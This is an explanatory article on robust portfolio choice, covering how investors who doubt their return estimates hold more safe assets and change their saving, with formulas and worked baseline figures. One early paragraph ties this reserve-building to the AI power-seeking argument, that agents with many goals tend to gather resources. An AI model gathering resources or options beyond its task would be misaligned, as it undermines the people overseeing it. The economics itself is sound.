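# Robust portfolio choice and the demand for safe, liquid reserves

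## The investor's problem with and without trust in the model

Robust portfolio choice is a branch of financial economics about investors who do not fully trust their own model of the future. Every investor must decide how much wealth to spend now and how to divide the rest between safe and risky assets. In the textbook treatment, the investor knows the probabilities of future returns. A robust investor treats them as a best estimate that could be wrong, looks for the least favourable model among those close to the estimate, and chooses the plan that does best under that model. In the standard models, this shifts wealth from risky assets into safe ones and often, though not always, raises saving, so the investor builds up a larger reserve of safe wealth.

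Decision theorists had been studying since the 1960s how people choose when they do not know the odds. Control theorists had developed decision rules that still work when the engineer's model of a machine is somewhat inaccurate. Starting in 2001, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent combined the two approaches, and Maenhout (2004), in *Robust portfolio rules and asset pricing*, applied their method to the choice between stocks and a safe asset.

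The reserve is also relevant to the debate about advanced artificial intelligence. According to the power-seeking argument in that debate, agents with very different goals will all tend to gain resources and options, because these help with almost any goal. An investor who builds up safe, spendable wealth for fear that their model is wrong seems to be an example. Whether it is one depends on exactly what the robust investor is trying to do, and to explain that we first need the problem of an investor who has no doubts about the model.

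### Merton's problem

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, considered an investor who earns no wage and lives off wealth. A safe asset pays a fixed rate r. A risky asset has an expected return μ and a volatility σ, the standard deviation of its yearly return. Its price follows a random walk in continuous time, so each shock is independent of all earlier ones. Merton (1971) showed that when all prices behave this way, nothing is lost by working with only two assets.

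At every moment the investor chooses how much to spend and what fraction of wealth to hold in the risky asset, called the risky share. The investor maximizes expected total utility over an infinite future, with later utility discounted at rate δ. Spending c gives utility c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ = 1. The parameter γ is risk aversion, which measures how strongly the investor dislikes known risk to wealth.

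The solution consists of two formulas:

risky share = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

spending rate = δ/γ + (1 − 1/γ) × [r + (μ − r)²/(2γσ²)]

The risky share rises with the reward for bearing risk and falls with the amount of risk and the investor's dislike of it. The spending rate is consumption divided by wealth. The expression in square brackets in its formula is a risk-adjusted return, which is the sure rate that would leave the investor as well off as the best mix of the two assets. For γ above 1, the spending rate is a weighted average of the investor's impatience and this return.

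Neither formula contains wealth or time. Merton traced this to two assumptions. With power utility, rich and poor investors have the same attitude to a gamble over a given percentage of their wealth, and with independent shocks, past returns don't help predict future ones. The investor therefore has no reason to change the plan, apart from trading to restore the same share after prices move. Merton also solved the problem for a different utility function, under which the investor keeps a fixed dollar amount at risk, so the risky share shrinks as wealth grows.

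Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023) provide a convenient baseline in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing*. They use estimates from US data for 1947 to 2001, with a risk aversion of 3 and a discount rate of 2%.

| Baseline quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected excess return, μ − r | 7.39% a year |
| Safe rate, r | 0.72% a year |
| Volatility, σ | 15.98% a year |
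| Risk aversion, γ | 3 |
| Discount rate, δ | 2% a year |
| Resulting risky share | 96.5% |
| Resulting spending rate | 3.52% a year |

The variance σ² is 0.02554, and three times that is 0.0766. Dividing 0.0739 by 0.0766 gives 0.965. The risk-adjusted return is 0.72% plus 3.56%, or 4.28%. One third of the 2% discount rate plus two thirds of 4.28% gives 3.52%.

An investor with $100,000 who trusts these figures puts about $96,500 into stocks, spends roughly $3,520 a year, and keeps about $3,500 safe, enough to cover about a year of spending. That is a bold portfolio for someone with a risk aversion of 3, and it results from the estimated excess return of 7.39%. Lowering that estimate by one percentage point lowers the share in stocks by about 13 points.

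### One parameter, two attitudes

An investor with risk aversion γ = 3 would give up about 1.5% of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it.

A separate parameter, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ, measures how readily the investor shifts spending between dates when returns change. If the safe rate rises by one percentage point in a world without risk, an investor with ψ = 1/3 plans for spending to grow a third of a point faster each year, and an investor with ψ = 2 plans for it to grow two points faster.

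Under power utility, ψ must equal 1/γ, so the investor's ψ and γ cannot be chosen separately. This is because the same utility curve applies across possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and across dates, weighted by the discount factor. The more sharply the curve bends, the more the investor dislikes unequal spending, whether between good luck and bad luck or between this year and next. The baseline's γ of 3 therefore implies a ψ of one third.

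The tie determines how saving responds to returns. A better risk-adjusted return makes the investor richer over a lifetime, which encourages spending today (the income effect), but it also increases the reward for waiting, which encourages saving (the substitution effect). Merton showed that the income effect is larger when γ is above 1 and the substitution effect is larger when γ is below 1. With logarithmic utility they cancel, and the spending rate equals the discount rate regardless of the investment opportunities available.

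A person who dislikes gambles need not be unwilling to wait. The recursive preferences that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed in 1989 give each attitude its own parameter. This separation helps in studying robust investors, because fear that their model is wrong can act much like extra risk aversion without changing their willingness to wait.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Merton's investor faces risk in the strict sense, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Ellsberg (1961) illustrated the difference with draws from urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

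Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A person wins $100 by naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people have no preference between red and black in either urn, yet would rather bet on the urn with the known mix. No assignment of probabilities can justify this pattern. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must think the chance of red in the unknown urn is below one half. The same preference for black means they must also think the chance of black there is below one half, but the two chances have to add up to one.

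Ellsberg did not regard such choices as mistakes. Many reasonable people make them deliberately, and consistently enough for a simple decision rule to describe the behaviour. A stock market investor's situation is somewhere between those of the two urns, because the investor can study past returns. Expected return and volatility differ greatly in how much the investor can learn about them from that record.

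### Why doubt falls on the expected return

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that the precision of an estimated average return depends only on how many years the data span, so daily prices are no better than yearly ones. This is because the average growth rate over a period depends only on the first and last prices. The prices in between do, however, improve estimates of volatility. If volatility is constant, the standard error of a variance estimate is about nineteen times as large with yearly data as with daily data over the same period.

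The standard error of the expected return is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. In the baseline, that is 15.98% divided by the square root of 54, or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the excess return therefore runs from roughly 3.1% to 11.7%. In Merton's formula, the lower end gives a risky share of 41% and the upper end gives 152%, which means borrowing to buy stocks. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 255 years of data from an unchanging market. Monthly returns over the same 54 years already estimate volatility with a standard error of less than half a point.

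The choice of statistical method adds to the doubt. Merton fitted three simple rules for how the market's expected excess return moves with its risk to US data from 1926 to 1978. The average expected excess return was 8.28%, 10.36% or 12.04% a year depending on the rule, and Merton thought the realised returns were too noisy to reject any of them. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of the equity premium*, Avdis and Wachter (2016) added dividends and prices to the estimation for the postwar period, which lowered the estimate from 6.4% to 5.1%. At the baseline's volatility and risk aversion, that revision alone would lower the risky share from about 84% to about 67%.

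Robust models of portfolio choice tend to treat the expected return as uncertain and the volatility as known. Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, gives a formal reason. The alternative models that Hansen and Sargent allow must agree with the investor's own model about which events are impossible. When the price moves continuously, the alternatives can therefore differ from the investor's model only in the expected return. The observed price path would contradict a model with a different volatility almost at once.

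This is a simplification. Merton's own figures show average market volatility of 27.9% between 1926 and 1946 and 13.8% between 1946 and 1978, so a cautious investor has reason to worry about volatility as well. Still, investors can track changes in volatility fairly closely with daily data, while they have no comparable way to track the expected return.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

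An investor with a range of probability models can use maxmin expected utility, a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived from axioms about choice in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The investor works out the expected utility of each plan under every model, then chooses the plan whose lowest expected utility is highest.

The rule explains the preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's experiment. Suppose a person thinks the unknown urn contains between 40 and 60 red balls and cares only about expected dollars. The worst case is 40 red balls for a bet on red and 60 for a bet on black, so each bet is worth $40, compared with $50 for a bet on the known urn. No single belief about the unknown urn produces both $40 values, because the worst case changes with the bet.

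Maxmin judges each plan by its value under the worst model in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this rule with a stricter standard, under which one plan beats another only if it does at least as well under every model. Few would dispute a ranking that meets this standard, but it leaves many pairs of plans unranked, and an investor has to hold some portfolio. Maxmin always gives a ranking, but it is very cautious. How cautious it is depends entirely on the set. For example, if a person allows any mix from 0 to 100 red balls in the unknown urn, both bets on it are worth nothing.

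Hansen and Sargent's robust control supplies a way to limit the set of models. The investor starts from a reference model, which is a best estimate that the investor does not fully trust. The investor then chooses a plan to maximize expected utility while imagining an opponent who distorts the reference model to minimize it. Balter and colleagues call this opponent a fictitious malevolent agent, since the investor does not believe that anybody is tampering with the market. The opponent's chosen distortion gives the worst-case model, which the investor uses to find plans that still work well if the estimate is wrong. The investor need not expect the worst-case model to come true.

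Pathak objects that the investor must know the reference model precisely to measure how far an alternative lies from it, and someone who knows a model that well might be expected to use it. The usual reply is that one can write down an estimate exactly and still doubt it, as people do when they report a standard error. It is harder to answer Pathak's further objection that new data do not reduce how far the opponent can distort the model, so this investor never learns how good the model is.

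### Relative entropy as a budget or a price

An opponent with a free hand would make every risky plan look hopeless. What holds the opponent back is relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability model lies from another. For two outcomes, with reference probabilities p and 1 − p and distorted probabilities q and 1 − q, it equals

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is zero when the two models coincide and grows as they part. Moving an even chance to 40% costs about 0.02. Moving it to 10% costs about 0.37. The quantity is the average log-likelihood ratio between the models when the distorted one is true, so low entropy means that data would be slow to tell them apart. (Detection-error probabilities, a common way to judge how much distortion is reasonable, rest on this link.)

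Under the budget formulation, the opponent may use any model whose entropy stays within a fixed limit. With the unknown urn, an even-odds reference model and a budget of 0.02, the opponent cuts the chance of whichever colour the person names to 40%, and the bet is worth $40 again. Under the price formulation, there is no limit, but the opponent pays a set price for each unit of entropy. In the urn example, a price of about $247 per unit leads the opponent to choose the same 40% chance.

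For a given problem, a suitable price reproduces the effect of a budget, just as a tax can reproduce the effect of a quota. But the same price may not match the budget when the problem changes. If the prize doubles to $200, the opponent with a budget still stops at 40%, while the opponent who pays $247 per unit finds distortion twice as rewarding and pushes the chance down to 31%. An investor whose opponent faces a fixed price therefore behaves differently when rich than when poor, except under logarithmic utility, and the constancy of Merton's solution is lost. Maenhout let the price vary with the investor's circumstances so that wealth drops out of the solution again. Pathak criticises this step for cutting the link to Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, while Balter and colleagues later justified it from a budget.

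When the bet is on a stock instead of an urn, the opponent lowers the expected return from μ to μ − σu, where u is the size of the distortion. This adds u²/2 of entropy a year. Lowering the baseline return by one standard error, 2.2 points, requires a u of 0.136, which adds 0.009 of entropy a year, or 0.5 over the 54 years of data. Eliminating the whole excess return requires a u of 0.46, which adds 0.107 a year. The opponent has no reason to go beyond that, because an investor facing a negative excess return could profit by selling the stock short.

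It also matters when the opponent may use its allowance for distorting the model. Balter and colleagues illustrate this with a stock that either gains 25% or loses 20% in each of two periods, with a 70% chance of a gain each time. An investor who doubts the 70%, but is sure that the two periods are independent and have the same chance of a gain, faces ambiguity within a family of models the investor has written down. An investor who suspects that the chance of a second gain depends on what happened first fears model misspecification, the possibility that the true process lies outside that family. The decision rule in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) treats the two fears separately. The investor takes the worst case over the models with a substantive rationale, then allows for further departures from them, each penalized more heavily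 the farther it lies from the set.

If distortion is limited only in total over the investor's lifetime, the opponent can concentrate it at the moments when it does the most damage. A separate limit at each moment prevents this. The opponent then lowers the expected return μ by the same amount at all times, and the robust investor solves Merton's problem with the smaller μ.

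## How fear of a wrong model moves wealth into the safe asset

The more of their wealth investors hold in stocks, the more they can lose if their estimate of the stocks' expected return is too high, and those who hold none lose nothing. Maenhout derived his rule for the risky share from this link between an investor's portfolio and the harm a wrong model can do.

### From a distorted return to a portfolio

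The investor holds a share α of wealth W in the stock (the risky share) and expects W to grow at a rate of r + α(μ − r), less spending. When the opponent lowers the stock's expected return by σu, this growth rate falls by ασu, so an investor with half their wealth in the stock sees growth fall by half of σu.

The opponent weighs this damage against the price of entropy, which requires both to be in units of utility. Let V be the highest lifetime utility the investor can get from wealth W, and let V_W be the increase in V from one more dollar. Slowing the growth of wealth by ασu takes away ασu × W dollars a year, which is worth ασu × W × V_W in utility. The distortion uses up u²/2 units of entropy a year. The opponent therefore chooses u to maximize

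ασu × W × V_W − price × u²/2.

The damage rises in proportion to u while the cost rises with its square, so a small distortion always pays and a very large one never does. The best choice for the opponent is

u = ασ × (W × V_W) / price.

Maenhout sets the penalty weight on the opponent's distortion u to W × V_W divided by θ, the robustness parameter. W × V_W then cancels, leaving u = θασ. The opponent therefore lowers the expected return on stocks by θασ², which grows with α, the share of wealth in stocks.

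The next step is to put this distortion back into the investor's problem. Stocks now add α(μ − r) − θα²σ² to the growth of wealth. The price that the opponent pays counts as a gain for the investor, because the two have exactly opposite aims, and it makes up half of the loss. Bearing risk costs another γα²σ²/2, as in Merton's problem. The investor therefore maximizes

α(μ − r) − γα²σ²/2 − θα²σ²/2,

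and the solution is

risky share = (μ − r) / ((γ + θ)σ²).

This is Merton's formula when θ is zero. For larger θ, the excess return in the worst-case model is γ/(γ + θ) times the excess return in the reference model. It shrinks as θ grows but never reaches zero, because when the investor holds few stocks, more distortion would do too little harm to offset the opponent's penalty. Maenhout's investor therefore keeps at least some stocks as long as the reference model has a positive excess return.

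Wealth moves into the safe asset because the opponent can distort only the return on the stock. The model assumes that the investor knows the safe rate r for certain, and there are only two assets, so any wealth the investor takes out of the stock goes into the safe asset.

### Why the price has to change with wealth

Under power utility, W × V_W is at least approximately proportional to W^(1−γ). If the penalty on entropy is constant, as in Hansen and Sargent's work, the worst-case distortion for a given risky share rises and falls with W × V_W.

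In the earlier urn example, where the person cared only about expected dollars (γ = 0), a larger prize made distortion more attractive. With γ = 3, greater wealth makes it less attractive. Doubling wealth divides W × V_W by four, because losing a given percentage of wealth reduces utility less when the investor is rich. The opponent then gains less from each unit of entropy while the penalty per unit stays the same, so the investor's fear of a wrong model fades as wealth grows.

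With a constant penalty parameter and γ above 1, the fear of a wrong model can fall sharply as wealth grows. Suppose the baseline investor behaves as if θ were 3 at a wealth of $100,000. If we ignore how the constant parameter changes the shape of V, the same investor behaves as if θ were about 0.75 at $200,000 and about 12 at $50,000. The risky share is 48% at the original wealth, 77% after wealth doubles and 19% after it halves. For γ below 1, the fear grows with wealth instead. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the fear does not change with wealth, and this is also the only case in which Pathak found a closed-form solution with a constant penalty parameter.

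Maenhout makes the penalty per unit of entropy proportional to W × V_W, which is wealth times the marginal value of wealth. When a richer investor has less utility at stake, the opponent who chooses the worst-case model also faces a smaller penalty. The two changes cancel, so the opponent's choice doesn't depend on the investor's wealth.

### The baseline investor with doubts

With θ = 3, the denominator of the baseline formula rises from 3 × 0.02554 to 6 × 0.02554, or 0.1532. Dividing 0.0739 by 0.1532 gives a risky share of 48.2%. The investor with $100,000 now holds about $48,200 in stocks, down from $96,500, and about $51,800 in the safe asset, up from $3,500.

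| Robustness parameter θ | Worst-case excess return | Risky share | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.39% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 5.54% | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 3.70% | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 2.46% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| 12 | 1.48% | 19.3% | 80.7% |

Even a little doubt moves a large share of wealth into the safe asset. Raising θ from 0 to 1 moves 24% of wealth, while raising it from 6 to 12 moves only 13%. The same θ has less effect on an investor who is already cautious. With a risk aversion of 10, an investor who trusts the estimates holds 29% in stocks, and one with θ = 3 holds 22%.

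At θ = 3 the opponent cuts the expected return by 3.7 percentage points, about 1.7 times the standard error of the estimate. The worst-case excess return of 3.70% is therefore inside the 95% confidence interval from 54 years of data, though near its lower end.

Holding fewer stocks protects the investor against this error. The table below shows the risk-adjusted return on each portfolio for an investor with γ = 3, depending on which excess return is the true one.

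| Portfolio | True excess return 7.39% | True excess return 3.70% |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% in stocks | 4.28% | 0.72% |
| 48.2% in stocks | 3.39% | 1.61% |

The robust investor's risk-adjusted return is 0.89 percentage points a year lower than that of the investor with 96.5% in stocks if the reference model is right, and higher by the same amount if the worst-case model is right. In the worst case, the investor with 96.5% in stocks earns a risk-adjusted return of 0.72%, the same as the safe asset. The two portfolios have the same risk-adjusted return if the true excess return on stocks is 5.54%.

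### More averse to risk, or more pessimistic?

The robust investor in this example holds the same portfolio as someone with a risk aversion of 6 who fully trusts the estimated excess return of 7.39%, or someone with a risk aversion of 3 who firmly believes the excess return is 3.70%. The portfolios are the same because doubling the denominator of Merton's formula has the same effect as halving the numerator.

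Maenhout prefers to describe this as higher "effective" risk aversion, equal to γ + θ. Pathak replies that this interpretation requires a single risky asset. For any θ, some lower expected return produces the same risky share, so no one could tell from that share whether the investor is more averse to risk or expects a lower return.

A gamble with known odds can reveal the difference. Suppose the investor faces a fair coin toss that would raise or lower their wealth by 10%. Because the odds are known, the opponent has nothing to distort, and a robust investor with γ = 3 would give up 1.5% of wealth to avoid the gamble, the same as an investor with that γ and no doubts. Someone with a risk aversion of 6 would give up 2.9%. Economists often judge whether a value of risk aversion is plausible by imagining choices between lotteries with known odds. Chen and Epstein (2002), writing about ambiguity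 in general in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*, argue that such judgements don't carry over to the stock market, where the odds are unknown. Maenhout likewise describes effective risk aversion as specific to the environment.

Spending decisions also distinguish an investor who fears a wrong model from one who is simply more risk averse. Pathak reports that Maenhout showed his robust investor behaves like one with recursive preferences, with a risk aversion of γ + θ and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, of 1/γ. In the baseline, effective risk aversion doubles from 3 to 6 while ψ stays at one third. An investor with power utility and a γ of 6 would have a ψ of one sixth, and so would adjust saving differently when returns change.

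### The dispute over the scaling

Pathak objects that Maenhout's scaling breaks the link to maxmin. Hansen and Sargent justified a constant penalty on entropy because, at the solution, it leads to the same plan as a suitable limit on lifetime entropy, and that limit defines a fixed set of models. Maenhout's penalty depends on the value function V, which itself depends on the opponent's choice under that penalty, so it is hard to see what fixed set of models, if any, the investor has in mind.

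Pathak also argues that the scaling defeats the purpose of a lifetime budget, which was to let the worst case change with the investor's circumstances. Under Maenhout's rule, the opponent makes the same cut at every moment. Economists who later adopted the scaling defended it mainly because it made the equations easier to solve. Pathak thinks that if rich and poor investors are to hold the same risky share, this should follow from their preferences, not from a later change to the equations.

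Pathak instead limits the distortion separately at each moment, using κ-ignorance, a special case of Chen and Epstein's model. In their model, each moment has a range of probabilities for the next step, and the investor's set of models contains every model that can be built by choosing from these ranges. Finding the worst model in the whole set then gives the same answer as finding the worst probabilities at each step, so an investor who makes a plan today will still want to follow it tomorrow. A lifetime entropy budget doesn't guarantee this, because the opponent may want to move entropy away from events that did not happen.

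Under κ-ignorance the opponent always uses the largest distortion allowed, and the rule becomes

risky share = (μ − r − σu) / (γσ²),

where u is now a fixed number. With u = 0.231, the baseline investor again holds 48% in stocks.

This u does not shrink as the investor gathers more data. Chen and Epstein defend the assumption with another urn example. Someone who keeps drawing from the same urn, replacing the ball each time, will eventually learn its mix of colours, but someone who draws each ball from a new urn, without knowing how the urns differ, may remain in doubt forever. The defence works for an investor who thinks each year's stock return comes from a new urn. It is less convincing for one who believes μ is constant but hard to estimate, since that investor's doubt should slowly diminish.

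Knox (2002), in *Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, had already found that Maenhout's version of robustness has the same structure as κ-ignorance. Balter and colleagues proved the equivalence for Merton's problem. They fixed the entropy budget at each moment and calculated how much more harm the opponent could do with a slightly larger one. This extra harm is the implicit penalty on entropy, and it is proportional to W^(1−γ), as in Maenhout's scaling. A fixed budget therefore implies a penalty that varies with wealth, and a maxmin investor with a fixed set of models would choose Maenhout's portfolio, which answers the most serious part of Pathak's criticism.

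However, the equivalence holds for one market at a time. Suppose the estimated excess return falls from 7.39% to 5%. An investor with θ fixed at 3 reduces the risky share from 48% to 33%. An investor whose opponent has a fixed budget still faces a cut of 3.7 points, which is now most of the excess return, and reduces the share to 17%. θ would have to rise to about 8.5 to match that choice. If the estimate falls to 3.7%, the investor with the fixed θ still holds 24% in stocks, but the investor whose opponent has a fixed budget puts everything into the safe asset, and does the same at any lower estimate. The two versions therefore imply reserves of different sizes when stocks look less attractive, and a θ measured in one market may not apply in another.

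*The Robust Merton Problem of an Ambiguity Averse Investor* (Biagini and Pınar, 2015) derives a similar rule for an investor who also doubts the volatility. The worst case combines the highest volatility the investor considers possible with the largest cut in the expected return. If the baseline investor thinks volatility could be as high as 20%, and u is still 0.231, the risky share falls from 48% to 23%.

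### When the wealth goes into other risky assets

Uppal and Wang (2003), in *Model Misspecification and Underdiversification*, extended Maenhout's model from one risky asset to several and let the investor's doubts about the model be stronger for some assets than for others. They used it to explain home bias, people's tendency to invest heavily in their own country's stocks. If investors understand foreign markets less well, they may avoid foreign stocks even when the measured risk is no greater.

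Pathak's version for several assets is easier to calculate with because it is Merton's formula with a lower expected return for each asset the investor doubts. Suppose home and foreign stocks each have an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.5. An investor with γ = 3 who trusts these figures holds 27.8% of wealth in each. If doubt lowers the expected return on foreign stocks alone by one percentage point, foreign holdings fall to 16.7%, home holdings rise to 33.3%, and the safe share rises from 44.4% to 50%. Only half of the wealth that leaves foreign stocks goes into the safe asset, and the rest goes into home stocks.

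The correlation between home and foreign stocks determines how the wealth that leaves foreign stocks is split between home stocks and the safe asset. Home and foreign stocks partly expose the investor to the same shocks, so an investor who sells foreign stocks can take on more of that exposure through home stocks. When the two have equal volatility and a correlation of ρ, home stocks receive a fraction ρ of the wealth that leaves foreign stocks. With no correlation, all of it goes into the safe asset. Wealth therefore moves into the better-understood risky asset only if the investor doubts one asset more than the other and the returns are positively correlated.

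Doubt can even make the reserve smaller. If the volatilities differ, then for each dollar the investor takes out of foreign stocks, they buy ρ × (foreign volatility / home volatility) dollars of home stocks, which can be more than one dollar. Suppose home stocks have a volatility of 10% and an excess return of 3%, foreign stocks have a volatility of 30% and an excess return of 8%, and the correlation is 0.6. The investor starts with 72.9% of wealth in home stocks and 15.0% in foreign stocks. If doubt lowers the foreign excess return they assume by one point, the shares become 83.3% and 9.3%, and the safe share falls from 12.0% to 7.4%.

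Vardas and Xepapadeas, in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, found that total risky holdings can rise even when the investor has the same degree of doubt about every shock. In their model, one shock drives the first asset, and the second asset responds both to that shock and to another of its own. The opponent must distort both shocks by the same amount. Holdings of the two assets never rise together, and both fall if the correlation is below √2/2, or about 0.71. For two assets with the same ratio of excess return to volatility, their condition for total risky holdings to rise simplifies to

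(σ₂/σ₁) × (ρ − √(1 − ρ²)) > 1,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the volatilities of the first and second assets. At a correlation of 0.9, the second asset must be more than about 2.2 times as volatile as the first. At 0.8, it must be more than five times as volatile.

These conditions are demanding, and the result also depends on how the model represents equal doubt. The second asset responds to both shocks, so distorting them equally lowers its expected return, relative to its volatility, more than the first asset's. At a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is about a third larger. In effect, the investor doubts the second asset more. If the opponent could divide the distortion freely between the shocks under a single penalty, all risky holdings would shrink in the same proportion and the exception would disappear. The example with home and foreign stocks is more convincing because the investor explicitly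 trusts one asset more than the other.

### When more aversion to ambiguity means more of the ambiguous asset

Doubt about which model of returns is right can raise demand for a risky asset even when the only alternative is a safe one. Gollier (2009), in *Portfolio choices and asset prices*, studied this possibility with the smooth ambiguity model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji. In this model, an investor assigns each plausible model of returns a probability of being right. The investor then calculates each portfolio's expected utility under every model and averages the results, giving extra weight to the bad ones. This extra weight increases with the investor's ambiguity aversion, and in the limit only the worst model counts, as in maxmin.

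In Gollier's counterexample, with amounts converted into dollars, an investor has $200,000 and values each dollar of wealth above $300,000 at only 30 cents. Both models of the risky asset have an average return of 40%.

| Model | Probability of being right | Possible returns |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 95% | −100% (chance 20%), 0% (20%), +100% (60%) |
| Rival model | 5% | −100% (chance 20%), −25% (15%), +75% (35%), +125% (30%) |

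An investor with no aversion to ambiguity puts $100,000 into the risky asset, just enough to reach $300,000 if it doubles. At that amount, expected utility is lower under the rival model, so an ambiguity-averse investor gives that model more weight. The most likely outcome under the rival model is a gain of 75%, so the investor would need to put in $133,000 to reach $300,000. Stronger aversion to ambiguity therefore raises the investment, first to about $120,000 and in the limit to $133,000. The investor puts in more because the asset looks worse, much as someone saving for a fixed goal may have to save more when interest rates fall.

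A maxmin investor, who maximizes the lower of the two models' expected utilities, would also choose $133,000, where the two are equal. The exception therefore arises because the models differ in the whole distribution of returns, not just the mean, and it would occur without the smooth model's averaging.

Gollier proves that more ambiguity aversion always lowers demand for the risky asset if the plausible models can be ranked by their likelihood ratios. In such a ranking, the higher the return, the more probable it is under the better of any two models relative to the worse one. Normal distributions with the same volatility and different means satisfy this condition. They describe an investor who doubts only the expected return, as in Maenhout's model. The two models in the counterexample violate the condition because some poor returns and the highest return are both more likely under the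 rival model.

Even when demand for the risky asset falls, it can't fall as far in the smooth model as under κ-ignorance. Gollier's investor always holds some of the asset if its average excess return across the models is positive, however strong the aversion to ambiguity. *Ambiguity, Prudence, and Optimal Portfolio Choice* (2025) adds that the size of the holding depends on whether this aversion grows as the investor sees bad events as more likely. If it does, holdings can differ considerably from those in simpler robust models, and strong concern about bad outcomes makes the investor respond too little to good news.

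## When doubt about returns raises saving, and when it lowers it

Doubt about the expected return on stocks cuts the baseline investor's risky share in half, but it can raise or lower spending. A worse return has an income effect, which lowers spending, and a substitution effect, which raises it. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, determines which effect is larger.

### Two effects of a lower return

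Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2022), in *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, start with a person who lives for two periods and can save only in a safe asset. Suppose this person has $100, no other income, and gives equal weight to this year and next. The table shows how much they spend this year at three rates of return.

| Return on saving | ψ = 1/2 | ψ = 1 | ψ = 2 |
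|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $55 | $50 | $40 |
| 25% | $53 | $50 | $44 |
| 0% | $50 | $50 | $50 |

At a return of 50%, the person with ψ = 1/2 saves $45 and has $67 to spend next year. If the return drops to zero, saving $45 leaves only $45 to spend next year. This person wants to spend fairly equal amounts in the two years, so the income effect outweighs the substitution effect, and they cut this year's spending to $50 to make up part of the loss.

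The person with ψ = 2 is willing to live on $40 this year in return for $90 next year. Once waiting earns nothing, they have no reason to spend less this year than next, so this year's spending rises to $50. For this person, the substitution effect outweighs the income effect. With ψ = 1 the two effects cancel, and this year's spending stays at $50 whatever the return.

### The robust spending rate

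The same logic gives the spending rate of an investor with an infinite horizon. Suppose first that wealth earns a sure return. By the definition of ψ, the investor plans for spending to grow at ψ × (return − δ) a year, where δ is the discount rate. Wealth grows at the return minus the spending rate. If spending is to remain a constant fraction of wealth, these two growth rates must be equal, so

spending rate = return − ψ × (return − δ).

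The first term is what the investor could spend each year without running down wealth. The second is what a patient investor holds back so that spending can grow. If the return falls by one percentage point, the first term falls by one point and the second by ψ points, so spending falls when ψ is below 1 and rises when ψ is above 1.

For a risky portfolio, the risk-adjusted return takes the place of the sure return, and with ψ = 1/γ the result is Merton's spending formula. Doubt enters only through this return. If the opponent has a fixed entropy budget at each moment, putting the worst-case excess return, γ/(γ + θ) times the estimate, into Merton's formula gives the rule that Balter and colleagues derive:

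spending rate = δ/γ + (1 − 1/γ) × [r + γ(μ − r)²/(2(γ + θ)²σ²)].

A larger θ always lowers the return in square brackets. Under power utility, more doubt therefore lowers spending when γ is above 1, because the factor in front of the brackets, 1 − 1/γ, is positive. When γ is below 1, the factor is negative and more doubt raises spending.

### An investor who saves more

The baseline investor (γ = 3) who trusts the estimates has a risk-adjusted return of 4.28%. This investor saves one third of the difference between that return and the 2% discount rate, and spends the rest of the return, which is 3.52% of wealth a year.

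With θ = 3, the worst-case excess return is 3.70%, half the estimate. The reward for bearing risk is proportional to the square of the excess return, so it falls by three quarters, and the risk-adjusted return drops to 1.61%. This is now below the discount rate, so the investor spends 1.74% of wealth, slightly more than the return.

An investor with $100,000 cuts annual spending from about $3,520 to $1,740. The $51,800 in the safe asset would cover almost thirty years of spending at the new rate, compared with about fifteen at the old one.

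The next table shows how the spending rate changes with θ. The last column gives the rate when the opponent is subject to Maenhout's entropy penalty instead of a fixed limit on entropy.

| Robustness parameter θ | Risky share | Spending rate, fixed budget | Spending rate, priced entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 3.52% | 3.52% |
| 1 | 72.3% | 2.48% | 2.93% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 1.74% | 2.33% |
| 6 | 32.2% | 1.41% | 1.94% |
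| 12 | 19.3% | 1.24% | 1.62% |

As θ grows without limit, both spending rates approach 1.15%, the rate an investor with the same preferences would choose if only the safe asset were available. Doubt about stocks can't push spending below this level, because the investor still trusts the safe rate.

Balter and colleagues attribute the lower spending partly to the worse return and partly to a stronger motive for precautionary saving, which is extra saving caused by uncertainty about the future. Under a fixed budget at each moment, the worse return is enough to explain all of the lower spending, because the investor spends exactly what a Merton investor with the smaller μ would.

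### Why the price changes spending but not the portfolio

At θ = 3, the investor holds 48.2% in stocks under both versions but spends 1.74% of wealth under the fixed budget and 2.33% under the price. The portfolio depends on how much extra harm the opponent could do if the investor held slightly more stocks, which is the same in both versions. The spending rate depends on the total harm, which differs.

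With a fixed entropy budget, the opponent lowers the return on 48.2% of wealth by 3.70 percentage points, which slows the growth of wealth by 1.78 points a year. If the opponent instead faces an entropy penalty, growth slows by the same amount, but the penalty counts as a gain for the investor and offsets half the loss. The risk-adjusted return is therefore 2.50% with the penalty, compared with 1.61% with the fixed budget, and two thirds of the 0.89-point difference goes into spending.

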